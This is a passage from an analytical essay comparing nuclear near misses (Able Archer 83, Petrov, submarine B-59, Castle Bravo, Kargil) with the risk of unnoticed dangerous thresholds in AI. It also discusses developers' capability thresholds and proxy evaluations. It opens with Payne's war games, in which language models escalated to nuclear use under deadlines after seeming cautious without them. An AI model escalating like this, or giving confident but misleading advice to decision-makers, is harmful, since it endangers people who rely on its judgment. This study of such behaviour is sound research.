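| Median of its highest escalation scores | 175 (nuclear posturing) | 900 (beyond a strategic nuclear threat) |
| Games in which it reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 17% | 100% |
| Games it won against other models | 0% | 75% |

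An evaluator who had seen only the games without a deadline would have judged this model cautious. Payne notes that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so the games cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effects of the scenarios' other details.

The scoring also favoured escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' choices, and a large enough lead won the game. Mutual destruction occurred only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war in the same turn, so a side that launched alone could win. This removes much of the shared risk that is supposed to restrain nuclear rivals. The prompts also encouraged escalation by describing one leader as highly tolerant of risk and telling some players that their opportunity might not come again.

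Escalation also depended on which model was playing. In the same alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini reached the level of a strategic nuclear threat within 16 turns, while GPT-5.2 and its copy stayed at signalling. Payne also had each model play both countries and found that its style persisted. These comparisons show real differences between the models, but they do not show how any of them would behave under rules that punished a one-sided nuclear strike. The percentages are also imprecise because there were only 21 games, and newer models have since replaced all three.

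### Players who risk nothing

War games have no real consequences for the people or language models playing them, so players may try things that no leader would order. History supports this objection about frequency, because no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, whereas players used them in Proud Prophet and in nearly all of Payne's games. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. He also considers whether eighty years is too short a record to show how strong human restraint is. Either way, the games are a poor basis for estimating how often a real crisis would escalate.

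Crisis simulations are better evidence about misreading. Fear can make leaders more careful about their own moves, but it doesn't help them predict how a rival will interpret those moves. It may even make misreading worse, since a frightened government is more likely to mistake an ambiguous step for the start of an attack. The officials in Proud Prophet faced no real danger, but they still had a strong reason to make the hotline work, because the strategy they were testing depended on it.

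The objection matters less for language models if the question is how the models themselves behave. Payne points out that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, but armed forces already use AI for intelligence analysis and decision support. A model that confidently predicts restraint could mislead a human leader for whom the stakes are real.

Neither Proud Prophet nor Payne's tournament measured how often players cross a threshold they cannot see, which is a more serious gap. Payne's models all chose from the same list of options and all treated the first use of nuclear weapons as a distinct step, so their mistakes concerned what the opponent would do next. A designer could give each team in an AI game a secret trigger for sabotage or war and record how often the other team set it off while believing its move was safe.

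## Able Archer 83: what happened and what historians dispute

Everyone who played Proud Prophet knew that the war was imaginary. Later the same year, in November 1983, Soviet forces watched as NATO staffs in Western Europe rehearsed the first use of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Historians agree that Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland armed some of their aircraft and went on alert. They disagree about why, how high in the Soviet hierarchy the worry reached, and whether war was ever close.

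### The tensions of 1983

In March, President Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announced research on a shield against nuclear missiles. In June the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, told the American envoy Averell Harriman that Reagan's government was pushing both countries towards a "red line", and that war could come through miscalculation. The National Security Archive (2013), a Washington research institute that collects declassified documents, published Harriman's notes of the meeting. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. In late October the United States invaded Grenada.

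NATO also planned to start stationing new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe at the end of November. The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), quotes the commander of Soviet missile defences comparing the American missiles to a cocked pistol at Moscow's temple.

Soviet commanders had particular reasons to fear a surprise attack. The most senior had lived through the German invasion of 1941. They also knew that an exercise could hide an attack, because Soviet troops had used one as cover for entering Czechoslovakia in 1968. Andropov, probably the only man who could immediately authorise the use of nuclear weapons, was seriously ill and had not appeared in public since August.

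But Andropov did not think the Americans wanted war. In 1981, as head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, he had told his East German counterpart that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one.

### Operation RYAN

The KGB ran a programme to detect preparations for a surprise attack, known as RYAN after the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". Its designers assumed that a government planning such an attack would show signs of it. KGB officers abroad were to look for unusually full car parks at government buildings, large blood drives, the removal of museum treasures and the mass slaughter of livestock. Computers were to combine the signs into a warning. In February 1983 the KGB sent preliminary instructions to some of its foreign posts.

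Most of what the West first learned about RYAN came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence and defected in 1985. He explained that KGB officers abroad had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it. The officers in London ignored Moscow's requests until they realised that Moscow was serious. Gordievsky, who never believed in the threat himself, later thought the reports they sent in the summer of 1983 might have fed Moscow's fear.

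Moscow could therefore ask for signs of an attack, receive them from officers who were only following orders, and take them as confirmation. A panel of presidential advisers that investigated the episode in 1990 called this a "self-reinforcing cycle".

### What NATO rehearsed

Able Archer 83 was the last part of Autumn Forge 83, a months-long series of exercises for which the United States flew about 19,000 soldiers to Europe, many of them under radio silence. Able Archer itself involved no troops in the field. Staff officers at headquarters practised asking for permission to use nuclear weapons and passing on the order. NATO's summary, published in *The 1983 War Scare* (Jones, 2013), dates the exercise to 7–11 November, but some other Western accounts give a start date of 2 or 3 November.

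The exercise took place every year, but for 1983 NATO had substantially changed its procedures and message formats for the move from conventional to nuclear war. In earlier years the imaginary forces started at general alert. This time, messages sent before the exercise moved them on paper from normal readiness through each stage of alert. Some American aircraft also taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads, and officers repeatedly called B-52 bomber flights "strikes", which an eavesdropper might have taken to mean nuclear strikes.

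In other respects the exercise was milder, with less simulated nuclear fighting than in previous years, according to NATO's summary. Reagan did not take part. His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, later recalled that the White House had kept the president and other senior figures out of it to avoid alarming Moscow. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had no memory of this, and NATO's historian wrote that nobody had ever planned for national leaders to take part.

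### The Soviet alert and Perroots's decision

The next table sets NATO's script beside what the real forces did.

| Date | In NATO's script | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November | – | Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany go on heightened alert |
| 4 November | "Orange", the imaginary Soviet side, starts a war | Soviet air units suspend all flights except intelligence missions |
| 5 November | – | An American general advises against raising the US alert |
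| 6 November | Orange uses chemical weapons | – |
| 7 November | The exercise begins, and NATO's commander asks for political guidance on nuclear weapons | Soviet national holiday |
| 8 November | The commander asks to use them and receives permission | The KGB sends its posts an urgent telegram, on this day or the next |
| 9 November | NATO's first nuclear strikes | The Soviet alert ends, according to Miles |
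| 10 November | NATO's commander receives permission for more strikes | Last day of the flight suspension, according to the 1990 panel |
| 11 November | More strikes, and the exercise ends | Soviet flight training returns to normal |

Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, who was intelligence chief of US Air Forces in Europe during the alert, described it in a 1989 memorandum that the State Department printed in an *Editorial Note* to its official history of American foreign policy. Intercepted messages showed that each fighter-bomber regiment in East Germany had orders to arm one squadron and keep it ready to take off within 30 minutes. If the order applied everywhere in East Germany, it covered at least 108 aircraft. One squadron asked to leave off its radar-jamming equipment because of an unexpected weight and balance problem. Perroots's analysts concluded that its crews were loading real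 weapons in a combination they had never loaded before.

Perroots saw the first report on the morning of 5 November and told his commander, General Billy Minter, that the Soviet activity was probably a reaction to the exercise. Minter asked whether to raise the readiness of the real American forces. Perroots advised watching carefully but said the evidence did not justify raising it. American aircraft stayed at normal readiness, and the Soviet units returned to normal within days.

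A further intelligence report, dated 2 December, described an alert throughout the Soviet 4th Air Army that had included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". American intelligence had also been slow to notice the suspension of flights, partly because the 7 November holiday seemed to explain it. Perroots wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known all this at the time.

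### American intelligence disagrees with itself

In May 1984 the US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Soviet leaders saw no "genuine danger of imminent conflict". The agencies reasoned that a government expecting an attack would have alerted far more than selected air units. They attributed much of the Soviet talk of war to a propaganda campaign against the new missiles.

William Casey, the director of the CIA, was less sure. He told Reagan in June that the Soviet armed forces had made large sacrifices to become less vulnerable, which made their fears look more genuine. The next day the estimate's chief author and a colleague suggested that Casey tell other senior officials he had not meant to warn of any immediate danger. The last part of *The 1983 War Scare* (Jones, 2013) also shows that the United States removed every mention of Able Archer from the version of the estimate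 it gave its NATO allies. This may help explain why senior participants whom NATO's historian interviewed in 2006 remembered no unusual Soviet reaction.

American assessments shifted after Gordievsky's defection. By 1988 the agencies accepted that at least some Soviet leaders had thought a surprise attack was possible even without a crisis. But analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency still attributed the Soviet measures mainly to the country's leadership struggle.

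Perroots, by then head of that agency, sent his memorandum as he retired in January 1989. He stressed that, according to Gordievsky's reports, KGB analysts had predicted that the West would attack from a particular NATO alert stage, "State Orange". American forces were simulating that stage when Minter asked for advice. Perroots wondered what would have happened if those forces had begun to raise their real readiness then. He added that he did not know how close war had come, "or even if that was a possibility at all".

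Two officials replied on behalf of the CIA and the government's warning staff. They called the episode worrisome but found nothing in the memorandum to change the agencies' judgment of Soviet intentions. They accepted that Washington had failed to give commanders in Europe timely advice, and noted that Perroots believed he had been right for the wrong reasons.

### The 1990 report and the "hair trigger"

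The memorandum also went to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent panel of White House advisers. Its staff read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. In February 1990 the board concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put its dealings with Moscow "on a hair trigger". Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015) published the board's report in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* after a 12-year effort to have it released. They call it the strongest evidence so far that the danger was real.

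A shorter State Department *Editorial Note* reproduces the board's account of the exercise. Besides the air alert, the board listed more than 36 Soviet intelligence flights and the use of helicopters to carry nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would fire them. It thought some Soviet forces were preparing to pre-empt a NATO strike or retaliate against one. According to the board, about a third of Soviet air force units took similar measures. Censors have blacked out the next few lines, so it is unclear whether this means a third of the whole air force or only of the units in one region.

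The board was more cautious than the phrase "hair trigger" suggests. It wrote that the depth of Soviet concern was "difficult to gauge" and that American intelligence had found no sign of large-scale preparations for war. It objected most strongly to the certainty of the 1984 estimates, which played down facts that did not fit their conclusions and did not warn readers what would follow if those conclusions were wrong. The board wanted analysts to set out competing explanations and compare the risks of acting on each.

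### Evidence from the Soviet General Staff

In February 1984 Colonel L. V. Levadov reviewed NATO's 1983 exercises in a confidential journal of the Soviet General Staff. He wrote that they had come so close to real combat conditions that it was hard to tell training from actual preparation for large-scale aggression. He opened the review with a similar remark by the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov.

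Levadov was writing for Soviet officers, so his remarks were probably not propaganda aimed at the West. They support the view that the Soviet military considered NATO exercises a possible cover for an attack. But he was reviewing a whole year of exercises, and he did not write that anyone in November had mistaken Able Archer for an attack.

The National Security Archive's *Soviet Side 1983 War Scare* (2018) concludes more broadly, from this article and other Soviet documents, that senior members of the intelligence services, the armed forces and the Politburo (the Communist Party's ruling committee) feared a Western first strike "to varying degrees".

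A CIA study of Warsaw Pact doctrine suggests how such a fear could have led to war. Soviet planners believed that the first massed nuclear strike might decide a war, so they strongly preferred to strike first once they judged that NATO was about to use nuclear weapons. If they had wrongly reached that judgment in November 1983, their doctrine would have favoured an attack. The same study acknowledges uncertainty about how far the war scare reflected a real fear.

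### Documents removed from the official history

The State Department published the official history containing Perroots's memorandum in February 2021. According to The Daily Beast's *State Department Deletes Records About Risk of Accidental Nuclear War*, the volume disappeared from the department's website in 2022 and returned in January 2025 without the Able Archer material. In November 2025, the *Washington Post* reported that the department had removed 15 pages. The National Security Archive (2025) republished them on 14 November. The removal is the first known case of the department taking declassified documents out of a volume it had already published.

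The institute had sued for a copy of the original memorandum, which the CIA refused to release. A judge ruled for the CIA because the agency had not properly taken part in the earlier disclosure, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2024. A State Department official cited these decisions as the reason for the removal. But the appeals court had not mentioned removing anything already in print, and the missing pages included records the lawsuit did not cover.

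The removal makes the episode harder to study, but it is not evidence that the danger was greater than historians thought. The volume still contains the shorter note, with the board's description of the Soviet alert. The deleted pages also contained evidence for the sceptics, including the CIA's reply to Perroots and a record of McFarlane's doubts about how much Gordievsky's reports had influenced Reagan.

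### The case from the Warsaw Pact archives

Miles argues that writers who consider Able Archer 83 a near miss have relied on Western sources to establish what Soviet leaders thought. Most of their accounts go back to Gordievsky, who told his story to a journalist and later published it in his own books. Later authors repeated it, so many citations can rest on one man's memory. Miles instead used East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet records.

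These records describe RYAN as a research project that was far from operational. The KGB housed it in a research institute, away from the departments that ran operations. About a month before the exercise, the KGB's foreign intelligence chief told the East Germans that the "central and fundamental decisions" about RYAN had not yet been made. Officials did not finalize the list of 292 warning signs until 1986. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, considered RYAN a waste of time. Miles concludes that nobody would have trusted it as grounds for starting a nuclear war.

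The Warsaw Pact also had better sources than RYAN. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, reported no sign of preparations for war. Soviet officers listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's system for releasing nuclear weapons and believed they would recognise a real order. In September, East Germany's defence minister had told his country's leader that the exercise would unfold much as in earlier years. The Czechoslovak military intelligence report on Autumn Forge gave Able Archer little more than a page.

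Miles finds no sign that anyone in the top Soviet leadership considered a pre-emptive strike. The Politburo held an emergency meeting the day after the Korean airliner was shot down, but its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic matters. Andropov was too ill to attend meetings, but his bodyguards recalled no emergency visits to his bedside. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a Politburo member, said the exercise never came to his attention.

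Other historians had reached similar conclusions. Vojtech Mastny found no well-placed senior Soviet official who remembered any alarm. Gordon Barrass wrote that Soviet observers "did not flinch" because they knew they were watching an exercise. Mark Kramer suggested that KGB sources had passed on baseless rumours, which Gordievsky then misinterpreted.

The archival evidence is incomplete. KGB files remain largely closed, and Moscow may not have told its allies everything it feared. One of Miles's best quotations may also predate Able Archer. It comes from an East German paper explaining that NATO's rehearsal of nuclear war did not reflect the alliance's view of the real international situation. The paper's title refers to the forthcoming Wintex/Cimex 83, a separate exercise that Jones dates to March 1983. Miles explains that Warsaw Pact analysts treated the two exercises together, but if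 the East Germans wrote the paper before March, it cannot show how they judged Able Archer in November.

### Which claims the evidence supports

Nobody seriously disputes that there was an alert. The American intercepts do not depend on Gordievsky, who knew nothing about the alert, and Soviet officials later confirmed that some military districts took precautions. Its extent is less certain. Miles (2021), in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, points out that an order to arm aircraft does not prove that crews loaded live nuclear weapons. He also argues that Perroots changed his mind because of Gordievsky rather than new information about Soviet forces. The memorandum contradicts this. Perroots received the report on the 4th Air Army in December 1983 and spent the next six months urging colleagues to take the alert seriously, but he did not have access to Gordievsky's reports until 1985.

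It is harder to judge whether Soviet commanders were afraid, because an alert can be a precaution, a signal or a response to fear. Miles thinks it was partly a signal that the Soviet Union was ready to respond to any provocation. But a signal has to be visible, and Soviet commanders ordered many of the measures in secret. The board thought the secrecy meant they were preparing either a surprise strike or to retaliate without provoking the attack they feared. The alert seems most likely to have been a precaution, which commanders could have taken without believing that an attack was probable.

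The timing of the alert supports the same conclusion. Soviet units went on alert five days before the start date in NATO's summary, so they were not reacting to a sudden discovery during the exercise. Miles also argues that frightened commanders would not have ended the alert on 9 November, just as NATO's simulated war turned nuclear. This argument would be strong if the date were certain, but in the board's account flights were suspended until 10 November, and American photographs from about 9 November showed armed fighters still on alert in East Germany. Some units may have stood down earlier than others.

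Soviet officers gave mixed testimony. General Andrian Danilevich, the General Staff's chief adviser on nuclear doctrine, remembered great tension but insisted there was never a war scare. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, then deputy head of the General Staff, did not remember Able Archer by name, but called Autumn Forge, which included it, one of the most dangerous NATO exercises. He had thought the United States might start a war, though he felt no immediate threat. Both men spoke years later, and neither had much reason to admit to panic.

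The evidence that the Politburo was afraid is much weaker. Ustinov, a Politburo member, publicly warned of a growing danger of world war around the time the alert ended, but Soviet leaders also used such warnings to turn Western opinion against the new missiles. A former Kremlin adviser later admitted that "we scared our own people". The Politburo could respond quickly in those months, as it did with an emergency meeting over the Korean airliner, but nobody has found a similar response to Able Archer.

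Local fear alone would not have been enough to start a war, because Soviet doctrine, Miles notes, required the Politburo's involvement in a pre-emptive strike. The CIA's reply to Perroots adds that no Soviet strategic forces had matched the high alert of the air units. According to Miles, some long-range missile bases raised their readiness and practised launches, but they stayed well below the level required for war, and the officers heard that the reason was the national holiday. The known evidence therefore doesn't show that war was close, but it leaves open how Soviet commanders would have reacted if American aircraft had gone on alert too.

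### What the case supports under each reading

If the board was right, one side approached a threshold in Able Archer that the other did not see. NATO officers continued a routine exercise while Soviet crews stood by armed aircraft, and American commanders had received no guidance on what the Soviet moves might mean. Perroots's restraint may have prevented a cycle in which each side's precautions confirmed the other's fears. But he held back partly because he knew so little. If the full report on the 4th Air Army had reached him on 5 November with no explanation of Soviet motives, he might have recommended an American alert, which he later feared could have been disastrous. More intelligence about a rival's forces would not have made the situation safer without an explanation of why they were moving.

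If Miles is right, the case shows how people can overestimate a danger in hindsight. Many books were based on Gordievsky's memory, and declassified American reports then seemed to confirm it, although they recorded what Americans believed about Soviet fears. On this reading, Soviet leaders stayed calm because they knew a great deal about NATO from a spy at its headquarters, access to its signals and experience of earlier exercises. This gives some reason for optimism about rivals who can observe each other closely.

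Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, accepts most of Miles's account but warns against taking too much comfort from it, because an annual exercise that Soviet observers recognised is a weak test of whether leaders would stay calm in a real crisis. He thinks the false missile warning that the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed in September 1983 may be more revealing.

Belief in a near miss may have done some good even if it was mistaken. A week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that Washington ought to reassure them. Torigian, drawing on Miles's later book, thinks Reagan's belief in a Soviet war scare helped persuade him to seek a more stable relationship. But McFarlane said Reagan had long planned to turn to diplomacy in his second term, and the State Department's historians could not establish what prompted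 the diary entry.

The evidence best fits a reading between these two. Soviet commanders probably took unusual and partly secret precautions against an attack they considered possible, while the political leadership did not expect one. The Soviet air force's alert orders and the KGB telegram that Gordievsky remembered from 8 or 9 November could test this reading, but historians have found neither.

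## Other nuclear cases and what near misses can prove

Writers who warn about unnoticed dangers usually cite other nuclear cases as well as Able Archer 83, including a hydrogen bomb test that went wrong, a false missile warning, a cornered submarine and the fighting between India and Pakistan. The best-known versions of some of these stories are doubtful or wrong, which changes what we can learn from them about AI.

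### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, in the Castle Bravo test, the United States detonated a new hydrogen bomb design at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the device produced 15, according to the laboratory's *66 years ago*. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and reached nearby islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

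The usual explanation is that the designers overlooked lithium-7, one of two forms of lithium in the fuel. They supposedly treated it as inert, but it contributed to the explosion. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), which discusses the safety of a particle collider, uses the story to show how an incomplete model can mislead scientists. Polborn repeats the story when introducing his model of dangerous technologies.

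In *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, Bates and Chadwick (2024) say the explanation is false. Modern Los Alamos computer codes show that lithium-7 added little to the yield, and a separate check at the Livermore weapons laboratory gave similar results. The explanation was easy to believe because estimates of how readily lithium-7 produces tritium, a fusion fuel, rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. Bates and Chadwick suspect an error elsewhere, perhaps in the equations for how the bomb's materials respond to extreme pressure, and think the real cause may never be fully understood. They published their conclusion without the calculations, so outsiders cannot check it.

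If they are right, Bravo is more worrying than the lithium explanation suggests, because experts underestimated a weapon's power by more than a factor of two and their successors still cannot explain why seventy years later.

But the designers had allowed for a large error. *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet 2013) reports that safety planners asked the designers for the highest possible yield, and that the designers gave a figure high enough to include 15 megatons. The head of the scientific task group kept aircraft at distances based on an even higher figure, which may have saved lives.

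About 665 islanders received excessive radiation because of a different mistake. The planners had left a margin for error in the yield, but they had misjudged where the fallout would go. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that fallout would have reached the islanders even at the expected yield, because the size of a mushroom cloud depends only weakly on the size of the explosion. A 7-megaton test that April produced a cloud of similar size. An AI developer could likewise leave a wide margin when measuring what a model can do, and still misjudge how the effects would spread.

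Scientists had faced a more extreme version of this problem in 1942, when they considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. As Polborn recounts, Arthur Compton, a leader of the American bomb project, would not go ahead if the chance was above about three in a million, and the calculated figure came out slightly lower. Polborn calls such precision fantasy, because the main uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model. If there had been a 1 percent chance that their model was wrong, and a 1 percent chance of disaster in that case, the total risk would have been about 1 in 10,000, more than thirty times Compton's limit.

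### The Petrov alarm

On 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite command centre near Moscow, judged the alarm false. He expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar had detected nothing. Investigators later blamed the false alarm on sunlight reflected from high clouds.

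Petrov correctly judged the alarm to be false, but it is unclear what would have happened if he had confirmed the attack. Accounts of Soviet doctrine conflict on whether Soviet forces would have fired back at once, as the popular version claims. According to the more reassuring account, the Soviet Union planned to retaliate only after nuclear explosions on its soil. The alarm also went automatically to at least three higher levels of command, whatever Petrov decided. A confirmed warning might then have led at most to a preliminary order that made later retaliation possible.

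Petrov therefore probably did not prevent a nuclear war single-handedly. But if he had confirmed the warning, commanders who had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier would have had one less reason to doubt it, and nobody knows how they would have reacted.

### Submarine B-59

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American forces hunted Soviet submarines near Cuba and dropped practice depth charges to signal them to surface. One of them, B-59, carried a nuclear torpedo. It surfaced on the night of 27 October because its batteries were exhausted. Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, was aboard. In a 1997 talk translated by the National Security Archive (2022), he described planes passing 20 to 30 metres overhead, searchlights, and gunfire close to the boat. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, was blinded and could not tell what was happening.

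Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine and so did not see the events, said Savitsky thought war had begun. Savitsky called for an emergency dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment blocked the stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the torpedo officer.

Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept unit on B-59, remembered a different sequence. In his account, also published by the National Security Archive, Savitsky calmed down after consulting Arkhipov and the political officer, and only then decided to surface. Peace News finds that two other officers agree with Orlov that the order to prepare the torpedo came while the submarine was underwater, and states that Savitsky needed the consent of both senior colleagues to fire. Arkhipov's own talk did not mention the nuclear torpedo or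 his part in stopping its use. He said only that a captain who dived on instinct would have believed he was at war.

Arkhipov's exact role is uncertain, but several accounts include an order to prepare the torpedo. B-59 seems a closer call than the Petrov alarm because the decision rested with a few men on one boat. The Americans meant to make the submarine surface and did not know how its captain had interpreted their actions.

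### Kargil and May 2025

Comparing the 1999 Kargil war with the 1965 war between India and Pakistan suggests that nuclear weapons limited the fighting in 1999. When Pakistan attacked Kashmir in 1965, India widened the war to other parts of the border. In 1999 Pakistani troops seized territory along a 150-kilometre front, but India ruled out a full-scale war. Kapur attributes this partly to fear of a nuclear response. Gerchicoff also considers nuclear deterrence the best explanation for why the war stayed limited.

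Kapur's interviews suggest that the same fear encouraged Pakistan to start the fighting. Former prime minister Benazir Bhutto told him that senior army officers were convinced Pakistan's nuclear deterrent would stop India from launching a conventional war in response to Pakistan's support for insurgents. For most of the 1990s Pakistan only supported insurgents, but after the 1998 nuclear tests it sent its own troops across the line. Its leaders also expected the danger of nuclear war to bring in foreign mediators on favourable terms, but Pakistan instead withdrew under diplomatic pressure.

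Kapur's argument depends on two different risks. Pakistan could start a small fight because the fight was unlikely to turn nuclear immediately, while India held back because a full-scale war might turn nuclear. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz instead saw Kargil as an ordinary case of the stability-instability paradox, in which nuclear weapons "tempt countries to fight small wars" by making large ones impossible. Both views assume that a small attack is fairly safe, and neither Kapur nor Waltz specifies how likely escalation has to be. Like Kapur's argument, Waltz's needs some danger of nuclear war to explain why India did not use its larger army.

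The fighting in 2025 went further. In April gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir, and the two sides exchanged air, missile and drone attacks until a ceasefire on 10 May. They still dispute how many aircraft each lost and whether American mediation ended the fighting. It is also unclear whether Pakistan made a nuclear threat. Its military announced a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons, and its defence minister then denied that one had taken place.

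Kapur had already noted that after Kargil many Indian leaders came to regard Pakistan's nuclear threats as bluff. By his reasoning, a less fearful India should retaliate more forcefully, and in 2025 it did. Pakistan should also become more cautious, but whether it did depends on who was behind the Pahalgam attack. The standard paradox explains India's behaviour equally well, since India has the stronger army, so the 2025 fighting cannot settle the argument. The two conflicts suggest that nuclear weapons probably encouraged limited attacks and helped prevent them from escalating.

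India's attacks have escalated, and that trend is more worrying than either conflict alone. India said it had raided militants across the de facto border in 2016. In 2019 it bombed a site inside Pakistan, and by the end of the 2025 fighting it was hitting Pakistani air bases. Since none of these attacks led to nuclear use, both governments may conclude that Pakistan's nuclear threshold is high. The attacks show only that India did not cross it on those occasions, and a different Pakistani leader might set it lower.

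### Working safeguards or good luck

The political scientist Scott Sagan studied accidents and false alarms in American nuclear forces in his book *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems where parts interact in ways nobody foresees and one failure quickly causes another. Sagan added that military organisations learn slowly from accidents because people hide mistakes to protect their careers and units.

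Safeguards can also create new dangers. In the 1960s the US Air Force kept a B-52 bomber with nuclear weapons flying near its radar station at Thule in Greenland, so that the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the station. In January 1968 the bomber on duty crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base. If it had hit the base and one of its bombs had produced a nuclear explosion, American commanders might have seen the signs they expected from a Soviet attack.

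Tertrais (2017), in *"On the Brink"—Really?*, is more reassuring. He examines 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents, and finds that the people in charge were nearly always careful and that even the worst incidents did not come especially close to nuclear war. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, suggests that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis. The London research institute Chatham House thinks the world has been lucky, because individuals sometimes prevented disaster by disobeying protocol.

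Both sides can cite the Petrov case, because he was a safeguard that worked, but another officer might have trusted the computer. Choosing between these readings requires knowing how likely the remaining checks were to fail together. Suppose three higher levels of command would each miss a false alarm one time in ten. If their mistakes were independent, all three would miss it once in 1,000 times. But if the same fear or false assumption misled all three in 2 percent of cases, they would all miss it about 2 percent of the time, roughly twenty times as often. Petrov's correct decision provides no evidence about the chance of such a joint failure, because nobody above him had to catch the error.

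### What 81 years without nuclear war can show

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and Avey (2023) adds that even conventional war between nuclear-armed states has been extremely rare. If the chance of nuclear war were a constant *p* each year, the probability of 81 years without one would be

*(1 − p)⁸¹*.

This equals 5 percent when *p* is about 3.6 percent, so at 95 percent confidence the record is compatible with any constant yearly risk up to about that level. A common shortcut, dividing three by the number of years, gives 3.7 percent.

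| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without nuclear war | Chance of nuclear war in the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 5% |
| 1% | 44% | 39% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 84% |

The record only about doubles the odds that the risk was 0.1 percent rather than 1 percent. The risk also varied over time, since October 1962 was much more dangerous than most months.

Counting near misses rules out only the most alarming estimates of the risk of war. If there had been ten independent near misses, each with an even chance of leading to war, the chance of escaping all ten would have been about 1 in 1,000, so they could hardly all have been that dangerous. But the record would still be compatible with a 26 percent chance of war in each. If all 49 of Tertrais's cases were independent and equally dangerous, the upper limit would be about 6 percent each. Anyone who claims that the risk was much lower needs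 evidence about how the safeguards worked.

### Which near misses become known

Secrecy keeps some near misses out of the public record. The submarine commanders' draft report of December 1962 did not mention any incident on B-59, and the story remained secret until a Russian journalist published it in 1995. Records of similar incidents may still be in closed archives.

Other cases may look more dangerous than they were. A narrow escape makes a better story than a false alarm that a technician dismissed in a minute, and writers may drop the qualifications when they retell an incident. The historical record could therefore omit some dangerous incidents and exaggerate how close the famous ones came to war.

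Tertrais also cannot show how much difference people's care made, because he has no post-1945 cases that ended in nuclear war for comparison.

The historical record is also harder to interpret when a catastrophe would kill everyone, because only people in worlds that escaped it could look back. They would all find no such catastrophe in their past, even if most worlds like theirs had been destroyed. Philosophers disagree about how much can be inferred from such a record. The problem is smaller for nuclear war, which would probably leave survivors, than for an AI catastrophe that left none.

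### How far the comparison with AI holds

The most important difference is that everyone would notice a nuclear explosion. Governments can misread each other's preparations, but they all recognise the line between using a nuclear weapon and not using one. Releasing a dangerous AI model may look exactly like releasing a safe one, so an unnoticed crossing is easier to imagine with AI.

The effects of nuclear weapons are also better known. Even after an error as large as Castle Bravo's, nobody doubted that a nuclear war would be ruinous. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, and experts disagree about what form one would take, which strengthens the worry. Developers can reduce this disadvantage by testing a model thousands of times before release, which is impossible with a nuclear war.

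Nine states have nuclear weapons. Few companies can train the most capable AI models, but many more people can use a model once its weights are public. The race models differ on whether more rivals make competition more reckless, but more actors create more opportunities for an unnoticed mistake. If each actor has an independent 5 percent chance of missing its own crossing, the chance that at least one does is about 10 percent with two actors and 40 percent with ten.

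Rapid change also makes AI harder to judge. Armed forces had decades to learn from false alarms in broadly similar nuclear systems, while AI developers may replace a model before they understand its failures. But some AI dangers would develop more slowly than a missile attack, leaving people more time to check a warning than Petrov had.

The strongest reason for optimism is that a crossing in AI might be undone. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a model may still be able to restrict the model or shut it down before anyone suffers serious harm, whereas nobody can reverse a nuclear explosion. This works only if the developer notices the ability in time and still controls every copy of the model.

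## Underestimated capabilities and developers' thresholds

To restrict a dangerous model in time, a developer has to know what to look for. The largest AI companies therefore define capability thresholds in advance in their safety policies. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which developers are supposed to strengthen their safeguards. They set it below the level they think could lead to catastrophe, so that a model can cross it before anyone is in danger. This works only if developers can tell whether their newest model has crossed the threshold.

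### From test results to a decision

No company can safely let people try to make a biological weapon to see whether a model helps them. Testers therefore use proxy tests, such as asking the model to find the mistake in a laboratory protocol for a harmless virus. If the model fails at tasks much easier than the dangerous one, the developer can rule out the danger. Passing is weaker evidence that the model is dangerous, because the dangerous task may include steps that the tests leave out.

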